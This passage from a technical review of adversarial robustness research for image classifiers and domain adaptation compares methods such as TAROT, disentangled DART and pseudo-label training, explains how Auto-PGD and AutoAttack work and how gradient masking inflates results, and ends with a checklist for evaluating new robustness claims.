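|---|---|---|
| RFA | 22.8 | 9.8 |
| ARTUDA | 33.6 | 12.0 |
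| SRoUDA | 29.6 | 19.1 |
| Pseudo-labels | 28.6 | 19.6 |
| TAROT | 35.7 | 22.2 |

On DomainNet, TAROT beat plain pseudo-label training by 7.1 points on clean images and 2.7 under AutoAttack. Its lead in robustness at 8/255 was smaller on Office-Home, at 0.6 points, and it had no lead on VisDA. The DomainNet result fits Yang and colleagues' expectation that alignment would help most on large, varied targets, where a teacher makes more mistakes.

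TAROT was also tested for robustness on domains that training had not used. For example, a network was adapted from Office-Home's art images to photographs and then tested on clip art. Over the six such tests with photographs as the target, TAROT averaged 47.9% clean and 29.8% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 43.3% and 28.2% for pseudo-labels. The gain in robust accuracy was small, at 1.6 percentage points.

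TAROT's advantage looks much larger in Yang and colleagues' own averages because they include the source domain. After adaptation from art to photographs, TAROT had 64.24% robust accuracy on the art images and the pseudo-label student had 19.41%. But TAROT had trained on the labelled art images, while the student had learned only from photographs. TAROT's robustness on the source images is still notable because its training did not include attacks on them.

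### The conflict claim

Huang and colleagues argue that adaptation and adversarial training get in each other's way when one network does both. They start from a bound on the sum of a network's clean and robust errors on the target:

robust error + clean error ≤ disagreement between f(x′) and f(x) + 2 · clean error

Adversarial training reduces the disagreement between f(x′), the prediction on an adversarial example, and f(x), the prediction on the clean input. Adaptation reduces the error on clean inputs. Without target labels, the network can also make the two predictions agree by changing the clean prediction to the wrong answer. Huang and colleagues call this "entanglement" and describe it as inherent in combining the two kinds of training.

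Both terms of the inequality are zero for a network that gives every target image and its altered copies the correct label, so the inequality does not prove that a conflict is unavoidable. It describes a way training can fail, and experiments are needed to measure how often that happens.

Their remedy, disentangled DART, has two steps:

1. Train any ordinary UDA model on clean images and freeze it as the teacher t.
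2. Train a second network of the same design to match the teacher on both clean and attacked target images.

The loss in the second step is

(1 − H) · [ KL(t(x) ‖ f(x′)) + KL(t(x) ‖ f(x)) ] + squared distance between the clean features of t and f

H is the entropy of the teacher's prediction, scaled to be 0 when the teacher assigns all probability to one class and 1 when it assigns equal probability to every class. Uncertain predictions therefore count less. Training moves both the clean and attacked predictions towards the teacher's clean prediction, not towards each other.

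The method resembles pseudo-label training with a fixed teacher, but it uses the teacher's full list of probabilities instead of a single label, and the student also learns to match the teacher's clean predictions and features. It does not fully separate the goals of clean accuracy and robustness, because the same student weights must handle both clean and attacked images.

### Results of disentangled DART

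Huang and colleagues compared their method with joint training based on PGD-AT or TRADES. In the joint PGD-AT version, the network classified clean and attacked source images and aligned each kind with the corresponding target images. The table shows results with CDAN at a stated ε of 0.1 (about 26/255) and 40 steps of size 0.05. "Attacked" means accuracy under I-FGSM, which is PGD without a random start.

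| Training | Office-31 clean | Office-31 attacked | Office-Home clean | Office-Home attacked | VisDA clean | VisDA attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDAN only | 88.2 | 34.7 | 68.9 | 34.5 | 79.0 | 48.6 |
| With PGD-AT | 69.9 | 59.1 | 57.3 | 50.1 | 62.5 | 50.9 |
| With TRADES | 78.8 | 63.9 | 62.9 | 57.7 | 66.7 | 59.8 |
| Disentangled DART | 88.0 | 87.4 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 77.0 | 76.9 |

Disentangled DART kept nearly all of CDAN's clean accuracy, and attacks hardly lowered it. These results would be remarkable at three times the usual CIFAR-10 radius, but several details suggest that the attack was much weaker than its stated size:

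- On VisDA, the undefended network kept 48.6% accuracy. Wang and colleagues' undefended DANN network kept 0.6% under PGD at 2/255.
- On one Office-Home task, accuracy under AutoAttack was 67.2%, above the clean accuracy of 66.2%. A correct worst-case test cannot give this result, because an image that the network already misclassifies counts as a failure.
- The method trained and tested on the same target images. Robustness on training images can greatly exceed robustness on new ones, as the wide 2017 network showed. Wang and colleagues held out a fifth of most target datasets for testing.

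Under AutoAttack, disentangled DART averaged 84.9% accuracy on Office-31 and 63.4% on Office-Home. Huang and colleagues list much lower figures for RFA, ARTUDA and SRoUDA, apparently taken from *TAROT* at a perturbation limit of 8/255. They also repeat a wrong average for SRoUDA on Office-Home, giving 54.7% when its individual results average 61.3%.

The comparison leaves out TAROT and the pseudo-label student. At 8/255, the individual Office-31 results average 88.8% for TAROT and 88.4% for pseudo-labels. On Office-Home, the two methods had 63.8% and 63.1%. On the 20 DomainNet pairs, disentangled DART averaged 38.1% on clean images and 18.0% under AutoAttack, making it more accurate than TAROT on clean images but less robust. The attack settings may differ, so exact rankings are unreliable, but these figures do not show that disentangled DART is more robust than simpler training with a fixed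 teacher.

### Joint training that works

Other experiments contradict the broad claim that adaptation and adversarial training conflict when combined in one network. In Lo and Patel's tests, adding the KL term and aligning both clean and attacked target images raised accuracy under FGSM by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 points. On the Photo → Sketch task, divergence-aware DART's accuracy was higher than ordinary DANN's by 8.5 points on clean images and by 74 points under AutoAttack.

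TAROT provides the most direct test of whether adaptation conflicts with robustness, because its parameter α controls how much adaptation takes place alongside adversarial training. For DomainNet's clip art and photographs, raising α from 0 to 1 increased clean accuracy on the target from 43.57% to 49.73% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 28.68% to 31.73%. Since both accuracies rose with more adaptation, the two goals do not always conflict.

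A narrower version of the claim may still hold despite these successes, because TAROT and divergence-aware DART both take their pseudo-labels from a separate model, whereas Huang and colleagues' joint baselines had no such teacher for the target. In the divergence-aware DART ablation, using the current network to label its own training images lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 79.5% to 67.9% on Photo → Sketch. A network trained on its own changing predictions can reinforce its mistakes, whether or not it also performs domain alignment.

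However, a frozen teacher alone does not protect clean accuracy. Huang and colleagues removed the losses that match the teacher on clean images and kept the one for attacked images. On two Office-31 tasks, average clean accuracy fell from 82.7% to 66.4%, and accuracy under attack fell from 82.0% to 54.3%. Much of disentangled DART's advantage over their joint baselines may therefore come from direct supervision on clean target images, which a joint method could also use.

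## How the methods are compared

Several of the improvements over PGD-AT described so far shrank or vanished when another group used a stronger attack, tuned the baseline or added a simple method to the comparison. A comparison is fair only if the test attack works equally well on both networks and the researchers have tuned both methods with equal care. When the target domain is unlabelled, the baselines should also include plain adversarial training on pseudo-labels.

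### Auto-PGD

A PGD test with a fixed step size can come close to the highest loss without reaching it. Suppose only one input value matters, and the loss peaks when that value has moved by 0.3ε. Starting from the clean image with steps of ε/4, PGD moves to 0.25ε, overshoots to 0.5ε, and then alternates between the two. After 20 steps it stops at 0.5ε, although it was closer to the peak after every odd step.

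Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD to choose its own step size, so that the user sets only the number of steps:

1. Start with a step size of 2ε, which is enough to cross the whole ball.
2. At each later step, compute the point that ordinary PGD would move to. Go 75% of the way there, add 25% of the previous move, and clip the result to the ball.
3. Keep a record of the point with the highest loss so far.
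4. At set checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size stayed the same there.
5. After each halving, return to the best point and continue from it.

In a 100-step attack, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At ε = 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255 and would fall to 0.0625/255 if it were halved at all eight checkpoints. The attack therefore searches the whole ball at first and later refines the best point found. The checkpoints scale with the total number of steps, so a longer attack also spends more steps exploring.

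Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 networks. When every attack maximised cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. The exceptions were mainly networks with masked gradients, where fixed steps of 2ε worked best.

### The attack's loss

The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. The table shows average robust accuracy over the 43 networks, in percent. The middle column is for the fixed-step version that was most often the strongest.

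| Loss the attack maximises | Fixed step size | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84 | 54.00 |
| Difference between logits | 50.42 | 49.46 |
| Difference of logits ratio | 50.47 | 48.53 |

Replacing cross-entropy lowered measured accuracy by more than four points, while adapting the step size lowered it by one or two.

Cross-entropy is a poor loss for attacking very confident networks. With two classes, its gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. If the correct logit leads by 1, this factor is 0.27. Multiplying all logits by 1,000 changes no prediction, but the factor becomes about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero, and PGD stops moving. This explains why Auto-PGD failed with cross-entropy but not with another loss on the network mentioned earlier. Nearly all entries of the gradient were zero, and Croce and Hein made ordinary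 PGD far more effective by dividing the logits by a constant.

The difference between logits avoids the vanishing factor, but it still depends on the scale of the logits. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) does not:

DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class. For the logits 5, 3 and 1, with the correct class first, DLR is −2/4 = −0.5, and multiplying all three by 1,000 doesn't change it. If the attack changes the logits to 3, 5 and 1, DLR becomes +0.5, and a positive value always means a wrong prediction.

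### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD with two older attacks:

1. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, with one run of 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD on a targeted form of DLR, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class. It takes 100 steps for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
3. FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, also with 100 steps for each of nine target classes. The attack succeeds if this perturbation is no larger than ε.
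4. Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses the network's outputs but no gradients, and may query the network 5,000 times per image.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The nine target classes cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only 9 of the 99 wrong classes on CIFAR-100.

Croce and Hein's results for four of the CIFAR-10 networks they tested show that each attack has weaknesses. Each row is named after the defence's first author (Carmon, Atzmon, Chan or Xiao), and the figures are accuracies in percent.

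| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Chan | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

On Carmon's network, which was adversarially trained with extra images, the four attacks roughly agree. On each of the other three networks, at least one attack overestimates robustness by more than 35 points. Targeted DLR was the most reliable single attack, never more than 12 points behind the best one on any of the 49 networks without a random component. On Xiao's network, the combined result is two points below that of the best single attack, because different attacks succeed on different images.

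### How PGD can flatter one method

A weak attack does little harm to a comparison if it overestimates every network's robustness by the same amount. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the WRN-34-10 networks that Pang and colleagues trained with the higher weight decay scored about 3.5 to 4.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under ten-step PGD. The drop was similar for PGD-AT and TRADES, so the ranking is the same under either attack.

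The gap is much wider for other methods. Wang and colleagues trained on attacked source images from PACS, a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Adding an alignment loss raised accuracy under PGD from 48.2% to 52.9% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 47.0% to 44.4%, so testing with PGD alone would have made the loss look helpful. When the network adapted from sketches to art, its accuracy was 28.5% under PGD and 6.2% under AutoAttack.

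The gap can differ even between two runs of the same method. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on CIFAR-100 with the same settings but different random seeds.

| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53.63 | 24.41 | 24.26 | 20.27 |
| Masked gradients | 55.93 | 28.72 | 12.15 | 10.42 |

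The second network has higher accuracy on clean images and under PGD but is only half as robust, so a researcher who chose between the two by PGD accuracy would pick the less robust one.

How often gradient masking occurs depends on β, the weight of the KL term in TRADES. Li and colleagues trained ten networks at each of three batch sizes for each β, and counted a network as masked if its accuracy under Square Attack was at least 8 points below its accuracy under PGD. Masking occurred in all 30 runs with β = 1, in 17 with β = 3, and in one with β = 6, a common choice. The original experiments that varied β used only PGD, so their accuracy figures for low β may be too high, although Li and colleagues found masking less often on datasets with fewer classes, such as CIFAR-10.

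Li and colleagues trace the masking to the attack that TRADES trains on, which maximises the KL divergence between two predictions. In some epochs, the masked network classified attacked training images better than clean ones, a sign that it had overfitted to that attack. Some runs recovered without intervention, with a slight drop in clean accuracy. To fix the masking, they suggest adding random noise to the inputs whenever a measure of masking exceeds a threshold.

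### Checks for gradient masking

The measure that Li and colleagues use is the first-order stationary condition. It estimates how much further the attack could raise the loss within the ball if the gradient g at its current point x′ stayed the same. For an ℓ∞ ball around the clean image x, it equals

ε‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x) · g

In the linear example used to explain FGSM, with the score in place of the loss, the measure is 0.7 at the clean image and 0 at the corner where the attack ends. A value well above zero at the end of an attack means that PGD has not converged, as happens on a bumpy loss surface. But the measure is also zero when the gradient is zero, so it cannot detect a network that masks its gradients by making them vanish.

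Square Attack can expose both kinds of masking because it needs no gradients. A white-box attack has more information, so it should do at least as well. If Square Attack or a transfer attack finds more adversarial examples, the white-box attack is using misleading gradients. If the white-box attack finds more, that is weaker evidence that the gradients are reliable, because Square Attack may be too weak for the network, as it was for Chan's network.

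Wang and colleagues ran two useful but limited checks, raising ε and adding attack steps. Adding steps does not change the result of an attack that has converged or one whose gradient is zero, so it cannot distinguish between them. If accuracy stays high at a very large ε, the attack has failed. If accuracy falls to zero, the attack works at that ε but may still miss adversarial examples at the smaller ε of interest.

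Records of the attack's path also indicate little about robustness. Durgule followed PGD step by step on 3,000 correctly classified clothing images per network. The average loss curves and the agreement between successive gradients looked similar for adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracy. The number of steps before the first misclassification distinguished these networks better, as expected, because it directly measures when the attack succeeds.

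### Adaptive attacks

AutoAttack is the same for every network, whereas an adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. The adaptive attack on MeanSparse, for example, approximated that defence's gradient. Croce and Hein, who introduced AutoAttack, recommend it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes attacks on thirteen defences from leading conferences. The defences' inventors had already tried adaptive attacks, but the paper's stronger attacks succeeded. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, so the paper concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. It also reports that defences that add to adversarial training are often less robust than adversarial training alone.

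Most of the losses added by PGD-AT's successors affect only training. The alignment terms, domain classifiers and stored examples are not used at test time, so the attacker faces an ordinary network with no added defence to bypass. AutoAttack is therefore a fairly good test of these methods, and adapting the attack mostly means trying other losses, more restarts and larger steps, as in the tests of logit pairing. Defences that purify images, detect attacks or make random choices at test time need an attack designed for them.

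### TRADES and PGD-AT with equal tuning

Even a perfect attack cannot correct for differences in how the methods were trained. In Pang and colleagues' survey of 21 CIFAR-10 methods, nine used a weight decay of 0.0002, eight 0.0005 and four 0.0001. The original TRADES code used 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues' improved PGD-AT used 0.0005.

Pang and colleagues therefore retrained TRADES with both values. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. All other settings were the same for the two methods.

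| Network | Weight decay | PGD-AT | TRADES | Lead of TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0002 | 48.72 | 50.94 | 2.22 |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | 52.19 | 53.83 | 1.64 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0002 | 49.03 | 51.18 | 2.15 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | 53.26 | 54.22 | 0.96 |

On WRN-34-10, the higher weight decay raised accuracy by 2.9 points for TRADES and 3.5 points for PGD-AT. Both gains are larger than TRADES's lead over PGD-AT at either setting, so a comparison that uses different weight decays can put either method ahead. TRADES with the higher weight decay beats PGD-AT with the lower one by 5.1 points, but with the values swapped, PGD-AT beats TRADES by 1.3 points.

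TRADES is still the more robust method in every matched comparison, including those in which the attack used batch normalisation's eval mode, so its loss does seem to add some robustness, though it lowers clean accuracy. On WRN-34-10 with the higher weight decay, TRADES was 1.6 points more robust than PGD-AT and 2.0 points less accurate on clean images. With its own best settings, which included label smoothing and the Softplus activation, PGD-AT reached 53.01% under AutoAttack, 0.9 points below the best TRADES network. Pang and colleagues list no TRADES networks of this kind with label smoothing, so the gap might widen again if both methods were tuned equally.

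Differences of this size are not much larger than the variation expected by chance. Pang and colleagues also trained TRADES at ε = 0.031, which is only 1% smaller than 8/255. Across five settings of WRN-34-10, accuracy under AutoAttack differed from the 8/255 results by −0.3 to +0.8 points. Such a small change in radius should barely affect accuracy, so much of this variation is probably chance.

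### DomainRobust

Studies of robust domain adaptation were even harder to compare, because they used different datasets, attacks and starting weights. Wang and colleagues built the DomainRobust testbed to run the methods under the same conditions. It covers 46 source-target pairs from four benchmarks:

- DIGIT has five sets of digit images, which form 20 pairs.
- Office-Home and PACS have four visual styles each, or 12 pairs per benchmark.
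- VisDA has computer renderings and photographs, adapted in both directions.

Wang and colleagues trained 11 variants of seven methods on each pair. For every variant, they drew 20 random combinations of settings (10 on VisDA) and kept the network that did best on labelled validation images from the target. They repeated this procedure three times, for a total of 29,700 networks. All methods started from the same DANN network and used the same image augmentation. The main results are for ε = 2/255.

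The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack on the target test images. "DART" here means divergence-aware DART, which has three variants. One leaves the source images clean, one attacks them by maximizing the cross-entropy, and one attacks them by maximizing the KL divergence.

| Training | DIGIT | Office-Home | PACS | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN, no defence | 53.4 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
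| PGD-AT on source | 61.7 | 29.9 | 47.0 | 28.5 |
| TRADES on source | 62.0 | 30.1 | 45.9 | 28.9 |
| PGD-AT on source, with alignment | 62.7 | 31.2 | 44.4 | 33.2 |
| ARTUDA | 70.3 | 37.1 | 58.1 | 46.2 |
| SRoUDA | 68.8 | 38.7 | 64.0 | 51.2 |
| PGD-AT on pseudo-labels | 68.6 | 39.8 | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| TRADES on pseudo-labels | 69.4 | 40.6 | 71.1 | 69.1 |
| DART, clean source | 74.4 | 39.6 | 72.6 | 71.3 |
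| DART, cross-entropy attack on source | 73.9 | 41.6 | 72.2 | 70.6 |
| DART, KL attack on source | 74.4 | 41.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 |

Wang and colleagues note that earlier work on robust UDA had not tested the two pseudo-label baselines. On three benchmarks, these baselines achieve most of DART's improvement over earlier methods. On PACS, the best DART result is 8.6 points above SRoUDA, the stronger of the two earlier methods, and TRADES on pseudo-labels is 7.1 points above it. On Office-Home, TRADES on pseudo-labels achieves 1.9 of DART's 2.9-point gain, and on VisDA, PGD-AT on pseudo-labels achieves 18.4 of 20.7 points. DIGIT is the only benchmark where an earlier method, ARTUDA, beats both baselines.

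Choosing the best of three DART variants for each benchmark also favours DART a little. On Office-Home, the variant with clean source images scores a point lower than TRADES with pseudo-labels. But the variant with the cross-entropy attack beats TRADES with pseudo-labels on all four benchmarks, by 4.5, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5 points. The highest VisDA figure, 71.9%, also calls for some caution, because the same networks scored only 71.3% under PGD, which is normally the weaker attack.

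DART ranked first on 35 of the 46 pairs, but the result can depend on which pairs a study includes. On PACS, a DART variant was the most robust method on all six pairs with cartoons or sketches as the target. When the target was art or photographs, a DART variant ranked first only with sketches as the source, and a pseudo-label baseline ranked first on the other four pairs. From photographs to art, TRADES on pseudo-labels scored 62.1%, compared with 58.5% for the best DART variant.

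Wang and colleagues also ran some pairs at ε = 8/255 and tested them only with PGD. Over the four pairs with SVHN as the source, DART averaged 82.1% and TRADES on pseudo-labels averaged 76.7%. More than half of that lead came from one pair, SVHN → MNIST.

### Tuning on target labels

In UDA the target images have no labels, so a user could not choose among 20 trained networks by their accuracy on those images. DomainRobust requires a validation set of about 330 labelled images for the photographs in PACS, or nearly 50 per class, and about 5,500 for those in VisDA. A user with that many labelled images could also train on them.

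Wang and colleagues reply that the results can still serve as an upper bound. That is reasonable for the accuracy of each method, but the methods may rank differently when the user has to guess the settings, because a method whose accuracy depends strongly on its settings then loses more accuracy. DART has two loss weights and a domain classifier to tune, while PGD-AT on pseudo-labels has none of these.

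DART also uses target labels to measure the accuracy that decides when it replaces its pseudo-labels, which the baselines in the main table do not do. On SVHN → MNIST, DART reached 98.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, while TRADES with fixed pseudo-labels reached 84.7%. When Wang and colleagues let TRADES update its pseudo-labels in the same way, it reached 96.6%. About 12 points of the 13.5-point gap therefore came from updates guided by target labels, not from DART's loss. DART's lead on the other DIGIT pairs may also come partly from these updates.

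For both purposes, their method would also work with a criterion that needs no target labels. Running all 11 variants with such a criterion would be the most useful addition to the testbed.

### Criticism from 2025 and 2026

*Auto-ART* (2026), which combines a review of nine sources with a testing tool, calls reliable evaluation of robustness "contested and evolving". It cites the problems with TRADES and work by Kassis and others on defences that use a diffusion model to remove perturbations. Some tests of these defences purified each image only once and computed gradients incorrectly through the random steps, which made the defences look more robust than they were.

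The review also describes a proposal to measure robustness without any attack, based on how well a network's features separate the classes. This takes about a thirtieth as long as PGD. But features may not reliably indicate robustness. In Waseda and colleagues' experiments, the network with the most similar clean and adversarial features was not the most robust. Such a fast measure could help in choosing which networks to test, but it cannot replace the attack.

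Randomised defences are especially hard to compare with ordinary ones. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 for a network of coupled oscillators that start in random states, trained without adversarial examples. This is higher than the 73.71% of RobustBench's top entry, but the attacks differ. For random networks, AutoAttack averages the gradient over repeated runs (20 in this case), and the paper says that the two kinds of result do not follow the same protocol. It also checks for gradient masking with black-box attacks, transfer attacks and attacks of increasing strength. These are the right checks, but an adaptive attack on the oscillators would be more convincing. Croce and Hein tested six earlier randomised networks, three of them at two radii, and in seven of the nine tests accuracy was more than ten points below the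 published figure.

Small test sets are another source of error. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) follows a checklist published by Carlini and others in 2019, which includes using adaptive attacks, using a variety of attacks and proving that they have converged. The paper reports AutoAttack results on 1,024 images. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 1.6 points, compared with 0.5 for the full 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Testing two networks on the same images reduces the error of their difference. If one network is right and the other wrong on 10% of the images, the standard error of the difference is about 1.0 point with 1,024 images and 0.3 with 10,000. Many of the gains claimed for new losses are smaller than two points, so 1,024 images are too few to confirm them.

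### A checklist for new claims

1. Find the norm, ε, number of steps, step size and restarts of the test attack. If the result comes from PGD alone, treat it as provisional until someone runs AutoAttack.
2. Look at the undefended network. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its accuracy should be close to zero, and if it is not, the attack is too weak.
3. Compare the attacks with each other. Be suspicious if AutoAttack lowers accuracy by much more for the new method than for PGD-AT, or if an attack without gradients beats PGD.
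4. Check the PGD-AT baseline against known results. With only the original CIFAR-10 images and no weight averaging, a well-tuned network reaches about 48.5% under AutoAttack with ResNet-18 and 52% with WRN-34-10.
5. See whether the researchers trained the baseline themselves, with the same weight decay, schedule, training radius, weight averaging and extra data. Figures copied from an older paper rarely meet this condition.
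6. Read clean and robust accuracy together, and for the same network. If one rises and the other falls, ask whether a different β would have done the same. That doubt applies to the comparison in which Mahdi and colleagues gave MemLoss and TRADES different values of β.
7. Find out which images the researchers used to choose the settings and the final checkpoint. Choosing on the test images inflates the result, and choosing by PGD accuracy can favour masked networks.
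8. Compare the gain with the spread between runs. On CIFAR-10, a lead of less than half a point from single runs means little.
9. For an unlabelled target, look for PGD-AT or TRADES on pseudo-labels from the same teacher and with the same starting weights. Also check how many target labels the researchers used for tuning, and whether they tested on images that the network had not trained on.
10. If the defence does anything at test time besides running the network once, look for an attack designed against that step, preferably by another group.
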